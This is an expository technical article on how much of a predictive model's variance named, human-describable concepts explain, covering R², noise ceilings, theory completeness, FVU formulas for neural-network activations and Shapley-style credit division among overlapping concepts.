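# How Much of a Predictive Model's Variance Human-Describable Concepts Explain, and What the Residual Means

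## Splitting variance into described, undescribed and unpredictable parts

A predictive model takes some inputs and predicts something else, such as the grade a teacher will give an essay, the decision a judge will reach, or the next word of a sentence. The most accurate models are often large neural networks, whose internal numbers don't readily show why they made a particular prediction. Researchers therefore often build a second, much simpler model from *named concepts*, which are properties with a plain-language description, such as "long answer" or "well-groomed", that people or a rating model can score on each case. They then measure how much of the predictive success these concepts reproduce, usually as a percentage of variance. The variance that the concepts fail to predict is called the *residual*. It attracts at least as much interest as the percentage, because people are tempted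 to read it as a sign of another concept that nobody has named yet.

### Variance, squared error and R²

The variance of a quantity is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. If the grades of a pile of essays have a mean of 60 and a variance of 100, a typical grade lies about 10 points (the square root of 100) from the mean. The squared error of a prediction is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual value. Somebody who has not seen the essays and wants the smallest average squared error should guess 60 every time, and that average error then equals the variance, 100. Explained variance, written R², compares a model with this uninformed guess:

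$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the model}}{\text{variance of the target}}$$

The *target* is the quantity the model has to predict. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 1 − R². A model with a mean squared error of 80 on the grades has an R² of 0.2 and an FVU of 0.8. Because R² compares squared errors, the typical error falls by less than 20%, from 10 points to about 8.9. "Explained" means only "predicted". For example, a barometer reading explains part of the variance in tomorrow's rainfall, but it doesn't cause the rain.

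R² depends heavily on the cases used to compute it. Suppose we fit the grades of 101 essays to fifty columns of random numbers by least squares. R² on those essays will average about 0.5, because with so many columns some combination will correlate with the grades by chance, but the formula will be useless for predicting the grades of new essays. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, therefore insist on data that played no part in the fitting. This can be a separate test set or, with cross-validation, successive slices of the data, each left out of the fit in turn. An ordinary least-squares R² on the fitted cases lies between 0 and 1. On held-out cases it has no lower limit, and a negative value means that guessing the mean would have been more accurate.

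Held-out scoring has a bias of its own, in the other direction. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) defines a population R², the share of variation that the best linear formula would explain if the analyst had the whole population to fit it on. A real study has to estimate the formula from a finite sample, and the estimation errors cost accuracy on new cases. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, derived the expected held-out R² for least squares when the analyst leaves out one case at a time:

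$$E[R^2_{\text{held-out}}] \approx \frac{n\psi - 1}{n-1}, \qquad \psi = \rho^2 - \frac{(1-\rho^2)(p+1)}{(n-p-1)\,D^*}$$

Here n is the number of cases, p the number of predictors, ρ² the population R², and D* a number between 0 and 1 that falls when a few cases sit far from the rest. If ten concepts truly explain 20% of the variance and there are 100 cases, the expected held-out R² is about 0.09, even with D* at its most favourable value of 1. It drops slightly below zero if twenty concepts together explain the same 20%, and rises to 0.19 with ten concepts and 1,000 cases. Tipton applied the formulas to a published study that predicted personality from smartphone behaviour, and found that least squares could not have been expected to beat the sample mean, though ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients, could. A low held-out R² for a list of concepts may therefore reflect a small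 sample as much as a poor list.

### The three-part split

How good could any prediction be? Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, start from the set of cases that share exactly the same inputs. A model has no means of telling them apart, so it must give them all the same prediction, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their mean outcome. Write Y for the outcome, X for the inputs and E[Y|X] for this group mean. The law of total variance then divides the variance of Y in two:

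$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y|X]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y|X)]$$

The first term measures how much the group means differ. The second is the average spread within the groups, and no model that receives only X can remove it.

Now let C stand for the scores on the named concepts, and suppose that each score follows from X alone, as the number of spelling mistakes follows from the text of an essay. Apply the law a second time, to the ideal prediction E[Y|X] itself, with the cases grouped by C:

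$$\mathrm{Var}(E[Y|X]) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[\,E[Y|X]\,|\,C]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(E[Y|X]\,|\,C)\big]$$

Cases with the same X always have the same C, so every X-group sits wholly inside one C-group. Averaging the X-group means within a C-group therefore gives the ordinary mean of Y in that C-group, and E[E[Y|X] | C] is just E[Y|C]. Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y|C])}_{\text{described}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(E[Y|X]\,|\,C)\big]}_{\text{predictable but undescribed}} + \underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y|X)]}_{\text{unpredictable from } X}$$

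Suppose that for the essay grades the three parts are 20, 30 and 50.

| Prediction from | Mean squared error | R² | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the mean grade alone | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| the named concepts | 80 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| the full text | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The concepts explain 20% of the total variance and 40% of the predictable variance (20 units out of 50). Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees either one without its total can easily mistake it for the other. A noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest R² that any model could reach, is a third possible total. The concept model's residual is 80 units, of which a better description of the text could capture at most 30.

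The split depends on its assumption about C. If the raters who score "confident tone" can see the student's name but the model receives only the text, the concept scores may predict differences in grades that the text cannot. The described part is then no longer contained in the predictable part. Random errors in the human scores don't break the split, because they contain no information about the grade. They only make the described part smaller.

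A similar nested split is familiar in cell biology. Bowsher and Swain (2012), in *Identifying sources of variation and the flow of information in biochemical networks*, used one to separate the variation in a protein's abundance into parts due to the cell's surroundings and general state, the copying of the gene into RNA, and the translation of RNA into protein. They stress that such a split is unique only once the order of conditioning is fixed. The order is hardly in doubt for concepts and inputs, because C explains no further variance after conditioning on X, but it is a real choice among several overlapping concepts.

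A factor can also explain little of the variance even when its effect is easy to see. Phillips, Hugues and colleagues (2021), in *The circadian oscillator analysed at the single‐transcript level*, counted RNA molecules from three body-clock genes in individual mouse cells. The average counts varied over the day by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1, but clock time contributed only a small fraction of the variance in counts between cells, because cells at the same hour differed so much.

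In practice nobody knows E[Y|X], so researchers use the best available model instead. Any error that arises because the model falls short of E[Y|X] is then counted as "unpredictable". Lundberg and colleagues call this learning error, to distinguish it from the irreducible error among people with the same X. They studied a contest in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict life outcomes, including the school grades of 15-year-olds, from 12,942 survey answers collected between birth and age nine. With 2,121 children in the training data, the best held-out R² for grades was 0.19. The remaining 0.81 includes both kinds of error, and Lundberg and colleagues interviewed families to look for the sources. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and by the term in which his grades were measured he had moved from the family dining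 room to the basement, where he often played video games, which no survey at age nine could have recorded.

A question about the basement, asked at age 15, could have reduced the prediction error. Error is only irreducible given a particular set of inputs, and Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that researchers should say so each time they use the term. Better measurements can turn some of today's irreducible error into predictable variance, but we can't know how much.

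### Outcomes, predictions and activations

When the target is the teachers' grade, the percentage of variance explained measures how well the concepts predict a real-world outcome. Much of the research instead uses the *model's prediction* as the target. A fixed model always gives the same prediction for the same input, so there is no unpredictable part, and concepts could in principle explain 100% of the variance. For an ideal model of the essay grades, the predictions have a variance of 50, of which the concepts explain 20, so the R² is 0.4. Real models also make mistakes, and concepts can predict those too. If a model wrongly predicts higher grades for long essays, "length" will explain much of the variance in its predictions but perhaps none of the variance in the teachers' grades.

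*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used simple linear models on named safety concepts to predict model outputs, namely the labels that large language models had given to texts. On held-out texts, the linear models matched 73–90% of the labels. This figure is accuracy, which is on a different scale from R². If 70% of the texts carry the same label, a rule that always gives that label is 70% accurate but explains none of the variation in the labels.

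The third possible target is the model's *activations*, the list of numbers that a neural network holds at one layer while it processes one piece of input. Researchers reconstruct each list a as well as they can, call the reconstruction â, and add up the squared errors over all the numbers in the list:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\,\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2}{E\,\lVert a - \bar a\rVert^2}$$

where ā is the average activation and FVE the fraction of variance explained. Numbers with a large spread dominate this sum, whether or not they have much effect on what the network eventually puts out. An FVE of 0.9 therefore does not mean that the reconstruction preserves 90% of the model's behaviour.

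### When a concept counts as describable

Any column of numbers can go into a regression, so variance should count as "described" only when the variables that explain it are usable concepts. A concept is usable if it has a name and a rule for scoring cases, and if raters who apply the rule separately reach similar scores.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure for naming concepts inside a language model and testing those names. Nine annotators saw only lists of words associated with the concepts, wrote their own name for each concept, and rated from 1 to 5 whether each list formed something recognizable. Eight annotators then scored one name written by a language model, two written by people, and two decoys from neighbouring concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The decoys matter because a vague name can seem to fit almost any list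 when there is no near miss to compare it with.

Krippendorff's α, a standard measure of agreement between raters, equals 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), seven language models classified the same 186 research claims with a shared codebook, and the study had set a threshold of α above 0.6 before anyone saw the data. Agreement on the method behind each claim passed, at 0.66, but agreement on the claim's wording reached only 0.56. Evidently, raters can have a codebook and worked examples and still not share a concept.

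Agreement among people also does not guarantee that a rating model measures the same thing they do. *Hotter and Colder* (2025) reports that human annotators of Icelandic blog comments agreed closely about "sympathy" (α of 0.83), while an AI rater matched their consensus poorly (0.24 on Cohen's κ, a related measure). On sentiment, the two figures were much closer, at 0.64 and 0.59. If someone had used the AI's sympathy scores to predict an outcome, the described part might well have come out too small, with the missing variance counted in the residual even though people already have a name for the concept behind it.

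### One relationship, several percentages

R² depends on the population as well as on the relationship between the variables. Let y = x + noise, where the noise has a variance of 1 and is independent of x. A formula in *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence* (2015), rearranged, gives R² as the variance of the predictable part divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. R² is 4/(4+1) = 0.8 in a group of people where x has a variance of 4, and 1/(1+1) = 0.5 in a group where x has a variance of 1. In both groups, y rises by one unit on average for each extra unit of x, and the prediction errors are equally large. Similarly, in a set of photographs where everybody is well-groomed, grooming explains none of the variance in any outcome.

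Heritability, a familiar example of splitting variance, is the fraction of a trait's variation *in a population* that is due to genetic variation between individuals (Lala and Feldman, 2024, *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*). People often mistake it for a fixed property of the trait, or for the portion of one person's trait that comes from the genes. The same genes account for a larger share of the variation when environments differ less. *Understanding the effects of education through the lens of biology* cites research in which the heritability of young children's IQ rose as their environments became less variable. *Diversity and its causes* recounts the geneticist Richard Lewontin's general objection that the division into genetic and environmental variance depends on which genotypes and environments the sampled population contains.

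R² can also differ between groups because the effects differ in size, not only because the spread does. Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020), in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, predicted years of schooling from genetic scores among British participants of similar ancestry. The scores explained twice as much variance in the poorest quarter as in the richest. If only the environmental variance had differed, heritability should have been lower in groups where schooling varied more. Instead, it was higher or about the same in those groups, and the estimated effects of the genetic variants were larger in the groups with better prediction. A study has to report the variances and the size of the effects along with R² to tell the two explanations apart.

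### Mutual information

Everything so far uses squared error, which detects a dependence only when the mean of Y changes with X. Suppose essays on two topics get the same average grade, but teachers disagree far more about one of them. The topic then has an R² of zero, even though it carries information about the grade. Mutual information, I(X;Y), measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y, whatever form the dependence takes. *A Mutual Information Approach to Calculating Nonlinearity* (2015) illustrates this with four noisy relationships that all have a mutual information of 1.32 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms): a rising line, a falling line, a wave and a bell shape.

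*On a General Theoretical Framework of Reliability* (2024) explains that mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, and that it has no upper bound. The transformation 1 − exp(−2I) rescales it to run from 0 to 1, so that 1.32 nats becomes 0.93. When outcome and prediction are jointly Gaussian, the rescaled value equals R², because I = −½ log(1 − R²), the relation that *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) uses. The same paper relies on the rule that processing the inputs cannot add information about the outcome, so concepts C derived from the inputs X can never carry more information about the outcome Y than X does. Mutual information can also be split into described and undescribed parts, since I(X;Y) equals I(C;Y) plus the information that X still holds about Y once C is known. However, estimating mutual information means estimating a whole joint distribution,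 which takes a great deal of data when X is a text or an image, whereas R² requires only predictions and held-out cases.

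## Choosing the total that the percentage is taken of

The named concepts in the essay example explained 20% of the variance in grades, and 40% of the variance that the text could predict. The second percentage is the fairer test of a list of concepts, because no list can describe the noise in the grading. But calculating it requires estimating the predictable variance, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers estimate it either by measuring the target several times on the same input, or by training the most accurate model they can and treating its error as the lowest possible.

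### Noise ceilings from repeated measurements

Suppose two teachers grade every essay independently. Each grade is the sum of a part that follows from the text, S, with a variance of 50, and the teacher's own noise, also with a variance of 50. The two teachers' noise is unrelated, so the covariance of their grades is just the variance of S, and their correlation is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})} = \frac{50}{100} = 0.5$$

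This is also the noise ceiling for predicting one teacher's grades from the text. A perfect model would predict S and miss only the noise, so its *correlation* with the grades would be √0.5, or about 0.71. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* explains that the square root is needed because two repeats both contain noise, whereas a model's prediction contains none.

With more than two repeats, researchers often use split halves. *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses* describes a procedure for brain recordings in which each test sound played six times. With six teachers in place of six playings, it goes as follows:

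1. Average the odd-numbered grades of each essay, and separately the even-numbered ones. Averaging three grades cuts the noise variance to 50/3, so each half has a variance of about 66.7.
2. Correlate the two halves. The result is 50/66.7 = 0.75.
3. Correlate the model's predictions with each half, and average the two correlations. For the concept model, whose predictions have a variance of 20, this gives √(20/66.7), or about 0.55.
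4. Divide by √0.75 and square the result, which gives 0.3/0.75 = 0.4.

The corrected figure is the 40% of predictable variance given earlier. The same concept model's raw R² is 0.2 against one teacher's grades, 0.3 against the average of three teachers' grades, and 0.34 against the average of six. Raw values are therefore not comparable between studies that average different numbers of repeats.

There are other ways to estimate the ceiling. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* treats the average variance between three brain responses to the same image as noise and subtracts it from the total variance. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* uses each of 20 repeats to predict the mean of the other 19 and takes the average R² as the ceiling. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* derives a ceiling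 for labels from people's disagreement about which emotion a face shows, since a model that gives each face one label will be wrong for everyone who chose a different one.

All of these methods become unreliable when repeats are few or very noisy. The correction divides by the estimated ceiling, so an error has a large effect when the ceiling is small. If the true ceiling is 0.10 and the estimate is 0.05, the corrected share doubles. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* reports corrected correlations above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. The study set a minimum ceiling of 0.3, chosen because it made the corrected correlations most nearly normally distributed. Such a floor keeps the results in range but understates the model's share wherever the true ceiling is lower. The subtraction method has a similar problem, since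 a few unlucky repeats can make the estimated noise larger than the total variance.

Even with more repeats, researchers must still decide what should count as noise. If the same teacher grades an essay twice, her taste affects both grades and raises the ceiling, whereas differences in taste between two teachers lower it. Anything available to both teachers but not to the model, such as the handwriting, also counts as explainable, so the ceiling may be higher than any model of the text could reach. Many outcomes, such as a judge's ruling on a defendant, happen only once, so there are no repeats to estimate the noise from.

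### Completeness

Economists have a more general version of the corrected share, which works with any measure of error. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define the *completeness* of a theory as the fraction of the predictable variation that it captures:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{naive error} - \text{theory error}}{\text{naive error} - \text{best achievable error}}$$

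The naive error is the error of a simple rule that any sensible theory should beat. If that rule is to guess the mean, and the error is squared error, completeness is the theory's R² divided by the best achievable R². For the essay concepts, completeness is (100 − 80)/(100 − 50), which is again 0.4.

To estimate the best achievable error, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, used a lookup table. For each distinct input, the table predicts the average (or most common) response in the training data, and held-out data then give its error. They tested theories of three kinds of behaviour:

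| Behaviour | Theory | Naive error | Theory error | Lookup error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing 50 lotteries | Expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Valuing 50 lotteries | Prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| First move, 359 games | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| First move, 161 games | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 67% |
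| First move, 175 games | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Faking coin flips | Rabin | 0.25 | 0.2494 | 0.2441 | 10% |
| Faking coin flips | Rabin and Vayanos | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

In the first task, 179 students in Zurich stated the sure payment they considered equal in value to a lottery with two possible outcomes. Expected utility theory allows for people disliking risk, and prospect theory also allows for them misjudging probabilities. Prospect theory had a squared error of 67.38, and no formula based on the lottery alone could have done much better, because students disagreed so much about the value of each lottery.

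The games were small matrices of payoffs that the players had not seen before, and the error is the fraction of moves that the theory predicted wrongly. In cognitive hierarchy theory, some players move at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and more sophisticated players reply to a mixture of the simpler ones. The theory has a lower raw error on the 161 games than on the 359, but it is equally complete on both sets because the 161 games were easier to predict. It is nearly complete on the 175 games, which are those where the best reply to random play is far better than any other move. Fudenberg and Liang (2020), in *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories*, report 76% completeness for the same theory on a different set, of 86 games, so completeness depends on the data set as well as the theory.

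In the third task, people tried to write down eight coin flips that looked random, and the theories predicted the eighth flip from the first seven. Both theories assume that people switch between heads and tails too often. The better one removes only about 0.3% of the error relative to perfect prediction, but it achieves 14% of the improvement that is possible using the first seven flips. The task also directly tests a named concept, the number of heads among those seven flips. A lookup table that records only this number achieves 59% of the full table's improvement.

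The naive rule also affects the result, especially for weak theories. The 2019 paper also sorts the students into three groups by their answers, and gives the naive error for this exercise as 91.13 in one table and 104.17 in another. Expected utility is 36% complete with the higher figure and would be 12% complete with the lower one, while prospect theory stays at 95–96%.

Zero is an even more lenient baseline. *A Two-Stage Cascade Model of BOLD Responses in Human Visual Cortex* measures R² relative to zero because the mean varies with the data points in the sample, but it also compares its model with one that always predicts the mean. This comparison is needed because a constant guess can score high when the baseline is zero. If essay grades have a mean of 60 and a variance of 100, their mean square is 3,700, so guessing 60 every time accounts for 97% of the variation around zero.

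### A total that moves when the best model changes

A lookup table needs many observations of each distinct input. The coin-flip data have about 170 for each of the 128 possible openings, but no two essays are the same. When inputs don't repeat enough, researchers use a flexible machine-learning algorithm as a stand-in for the best achievable prediction, as *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) explains. The best achievable accuracy may be higher than that algorithm's. When a better algorithm replaces it, the denominator grows and the described share falls, even though the description and its accuracy haven't changed.

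In the 2019 paper, an ensemble of decision trees had an error of 0.45 on the 359 games, while the lookup table had an error of 0.41. If the trees had been the best model available, cognitive hierarchy theory would have been 81% complete instead of 68%.

More data can do the same as a better algorithm. The paper reports the lookup table's error on random fractions of the coin-flip data. Holding the error of the Rabin and Vayanos theory at 0.2492 gives these shares:

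| Data used | Lookup error | Implied completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2592 | undefined (worse than the naive 0.25) |
| 30% | 0.2479 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.2458 | 19% |
| 100% | 0.2441 | 14% |

With 10% of the data, the supposed best predictor does worse than guessing one half every time. The theory looks almost three times as complete with 30% of the data as it does with all of it. The curve is flattening by the time all the data is used, so the completeness estimate at that point is probably close to the truth.

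Adding inputs also raises the ceiling. Sorting the students into groups reduced the lookup error for lotteries to 55.45. Measured against that error, the original prospect theory would fall from 95% to about 75% complete, though the comparison is rough because the grouped exercise used different test cases.

Liang's review lists several tasks in which economic theories predict roughly as well as flexible algorithms, including the valuation of simple lotteries, and several in which they do much worse. For example, Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita found that a standard theory of learning in repeated games was only about 30% complete. The features most important to the algorithms' predictions suggested that players sorted their moves into two classes and avoided repeating a class. Once the researchers added this pattern to the theory, it predicted as well as the best algorithm they had, though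 a stronger algorithm could still outperform it.

If the target is a model's prediction instead of the real outcome, a new model changes the target. The described share can then rise or fall, depending on whether the new model relies more or less on the named concepts. It helps if a study reports the errors as well as the ratio, so readers can recompute the share when a better model comes out.

### How much the description could have explained anyway

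A high share is less impressive if the description could have fitted almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang therefore measure a theory's *restrictiveness* in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* They generate random data sets that obey a few basic rules (for example, a lottery with better prizes must be worth more), fit the theory to each, and divide its average error by that of the naive rule. A score of 0 means the theory can fit every such data set, and a score of 1 means it does no better than the naive rule.

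On 25 lotteries with only gains, prospect theory was 95% complete, but its restrictiveness was 0.28, so it would have predicted well for most imaginable populations. A rival theory, disappointment aversion, ruled out more behaviour (its restrictiveness was 0.47), including much of what the students did (it was only 27% complete). Prospect theory's restrictiveness rises to 0.57 for lotteries with three outcomes and to 0.83 for those with six, so success on those would be stronger evidence for the theory.

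Their study of microfinance in 43 Indian villages is closest to a regression on named concepts. They predicted the share of households that took a loan from up to eight properties of each village's social network, such as how well connected its leaders were. Completeness, which here is the R² on the fitted villages, was 0.26 with one property, 0.35 with four and 0.36 with eight. Restrictiveness fell by about 0.024 with each added property. The last four properties together raised R² by 0.013, less than four columns of random numbers would add on average.

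The number of parameters is a poor measure of a theory's flexibility. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) simulates choices from two theories with two parameters each and tests which theory several criteria select. When expected utility had generated the data, the criteria that penalize only the number of parameters selected it 48% of the time, because the other theory was flexible enough to fit the same data. A criterion that also measures how many different data sets each theory can fit selected the correct theory 99% of the time.

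*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) goes further by taking parameter values from earlier research instead of fitting them to the test data. With these values, prospect theory keeps 66% of its fitted completeness, expected utility 85% and disappointment aversion 3%. A study of named concepts could similarly fix the concepts' weights in advance, which would separate what the concepts predict from what the fitting adds.

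### R², AUC and log loss

For yes-or-no outcomes, studies often report log loss or AUC instead of R². *Log loss* is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and depends only on the order of the scores.

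Suppose half of all essays pass. A model that reads the full text sorts them into two equal groups, with pass rates of 90% and 10%. Sorting them by the named concepts also gives two equal groups, but with pass rates of 70% and 30%.

| Scale | Guessing 50% | Named concepts | Full text | Described share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 25% |
| Log loss | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.325 | 22% |
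| Misclassification | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 50% |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 50% |

The concepts move the predicted probability 20 points away from one half, and the full text moves it 40. Here AUC and misclassification improve in proportion to that distance, so the concepts account for half of the improvement in each. Squared error improves in proportion to the square of the distance, so the concepts account for a quarter of that improvement. All four shares are correct, but it would be wrong to report a 50% share of AUC as 50% of the variance.

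The scale can also change which theory scores higher. In the game experiments, cognitive hierarchy theory always predicted the same most likely move as a simpler theory in which everybody replies, with some random error, to random play, so counting wrong predictions cannot separate the two. Log loss can, because it also depends on how well a theory predicts the less common moves. By that measure, Fudenberg and colleagues report that the simpler theory is 72.7% complete and cognitive hierarchy only 43.6%.

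For the coin flips, Fudenberg and colleagues repeated their analysis with misclassification in place of squared error. This reversed the order of the two theories, with 19% for Rabin and 9% for Rabin and Vayanos. These percentages are doubtful because they use a misclassification rate of 0.23 for the lookup table. If the table's squared error is 0.2441, the probability of heads is typically within about 0.08 of one half, and no rule could get much fewer than 42% of the flips wrong. Using 42% instead would give shares of roughly 60% and 30%. The order would stay the same because both theories are compared with the same table, but their difference in squared error was well within the sampling error.

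Cueva proposes a version of completeness on the log scale. A theory that gives high probability to what people do also allows a shorter encoding of the data, and completeness is the compression achieved divided by the compression possible. The limit on compression is the entropy of the source, which is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the true probabilities. In the essay example, this entropy is the full-text model's 0.325, provided that no other model could do better.

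### Two definitions of FVU for activations

The choice of total causes trouble even when there is no noise to correct for. For a neural network's activations, researchers use two different formulas under the name "fraction of variance unexplained". With aᵢ for the activation on sample i, âᵢ for its reconstruction, ā for the average activation and N for the number of samples, they are

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert a_i-\hat a_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert a_i-\bar a\rVert^2} \qquad \text{FVU}_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\lVert a_i-\hat a_i\rVert^2}{\lVert a_i-\bar a\rVert^2}$$

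The first formula divides the total error by the total variance, which equals one minus the explained variance defined earlier. The second computes a ratio for each sample and averages the ratios. For example, if two samples have squared deviations from the mean of 100 and 1, and squared errors of 10 and 0.5, the first formula gives 10.5/101, or 10.4%. The second gives the average of 10% and 50%, or 30%.

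The formulas agree if the error is the same fraction of the deviation on every sample. Otherwise the second gives extra weight to samples close to the mean, where the denominator is small. If we add a third sample with a squared deviation of 0.01 and a squared error of 0.5, the first formula gives 10.9% and the second gives nearly 1,700%. The second formula does not give a fraction of the variance in any ordinary sense, because one unremarkable sample can push it that high.

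Both formulas have been used in practice. SAELens and SAEBench, two software packages for training and testing sparse autoencoders (learned dictionaries that rebuild activations from many features), have reported explained variance based on the average of ratios. A researcher who scored a simple clustering method with the first formula and took the autoencoders' scores from SAEBench had to correct the comparison, and then suggested that SAEBench's developers change the formula or offer both. Explained-variance figures from different versions of such tools may therefore not be comparable, and a paper should print the formula it used. The two measures were roughly proportional among autoencoders trained on the same layer, so rankings within a layer may stay the same under either formula, but the ratio between the measures differed from layer to layer.

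## Dividing credit among concepts that overlap

When a list of concepts explains 31% of the variance in essay grades, readers usually want to know how much each concept contributes. If the concepts are uncorrelated and the formula is linear, each concept's share is the R² it reaches alone, because these values add up to the joint R², as *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value* (2024) notes. But named concepts usually overlap. Essays with a rich vocabulary also tend to have complex sentences, so the two concepts predict some of the same differences in grades. Statisticians have several rules for dividing the joint R² among overlapping concepts, which can give very different answers on the same data.

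### Unique and shared parts

Suppose "rich vocabulary" and "complex sentences" each correlate 0.5 with the grade and 0.6 with each other. Each has an R² of 0.5² = 0.25 alone. If r₁ and r₂ are the concepts' correlations with the target and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, a least-squares regression on both has

$$R^2_{12} = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2} = \frac{0.25+0.25-0.30}{0.64} = 0.3125$$

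Two regressions are *nested* if one uses all the predictors of the other and some more. The difference between their R² values is the gain from the extra predictors. A concept's *unique* part is its gain when it enters last:

$$U_1 = R^2_{12} - R^2_2 = 0.3125 - 0.25 = 0.0625$$

The other concept's unique part is also 0.0625, so the two together account for only 0.125 of the 0.3125. Commonality analysis assigns the rest to the pair:

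$$C_{12} = R^2_1 + R^2_2 - R^2_{12} = 0.1875$$

This shared part is 60% of the explained variance. Either concept could predict it, so these correlations give no basis for crediting it to one rather than the other. Three concepts give seven parts (three unique, three shared by a pair and one shared by all) and ten give 1,023, so researchers usually sort the concepts into a few groups first.

The unique part measures how much explained variance we would lose by dropping a concept, but it doesn't reliably show whether the concept is related to the target. If the two concepts correlated 0.95 with each other, each would uniquely explain only 0.6% of the variance, even though each would explain 25% alone. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports that even when features were only moderately correlated, about half of the explained variance could not be assigned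 to any one of them. The split also depends on how accurately raters score each concept, because a noisy score leaves more variance for overlapping concepts to explain.

### Averaging over orders of entry

If vocabulary enters the regression first, it gets 0.25 and complex sentences get 0.0625. Reversing the order swaps the two figures. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is the average over all possible orders. For concept j in a set P of p concepts,

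$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq P\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[R^2(S\cup\{j\}) - R^2(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before j. In the example, each concept gets (0.25 + 0.0625)/2 = 0.156. The values always add up to the joint R², but computing them takes a regression for each of the 2^p subsets, as *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) explains. Statisticians also call this measure LMG, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed the averaging in a 1980 textbook.

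With two concepts, the Shapley rule splits the shared part equally between them, a convention that the data may not support. Suppose teachers reward only vocabulary, and complex sentences correlate with the grade only because they correlate with vocabulary. Their correlation with the grade is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. They add nothing once vocabulary is in the regression, but their Shapley value is still 0.045.

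The values also depend on which other concepts are on the list. If we add an exact copy of the vocabulary score to the original example, the joint R² stays at 0.3125, but the two vocabulary scores now get 0.094 each, or 0.1875 together, while complex sentences fall from 0.156 to 0.125. A list with five versions of "well written" and one of "well argued" will therefore shift credit towards the writing.

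### The Pratt measure and suppression

The Pratt measure needs only one regression. It multiplies each concept's weight β in the joint regression by the concept's correlation with the target, after all variables have been scaled to a variance of 1:

$$P_j = \beta_j\, r_j, \qquad \sum_j P_j = R^2$$

Both weights in the original example are 0.3125, so both concepts get 0.3125 × 0.5 = 0.156, which equals their Shapley values because the concepts are interchangeable. The two measures differ whenever concept 2 has a weaker correlation with the target than concept 1 does. In the next table, concept 1 always has a correlation of 0.5 with the target and 0.6 with concept 2.

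| r₂ | Joint R² | Unique (1, 2) | Shared | Shapley (1, 2) | Pratt (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.063, 0.063 | 0.188 | 0.156, 0.156 | 0.156, 0.156 |
| 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.160, 0 | 0.090 | 0.205, 0.045 | 0.250, 0 |
| 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.250, 0.028 | 0 | 0.250, 0.028 | 0.313, −0.035 |
| 0 | 0.391 | 0.391, 0.141 | −0.141 | 0.320, 0.070 | 0.391, 0 |

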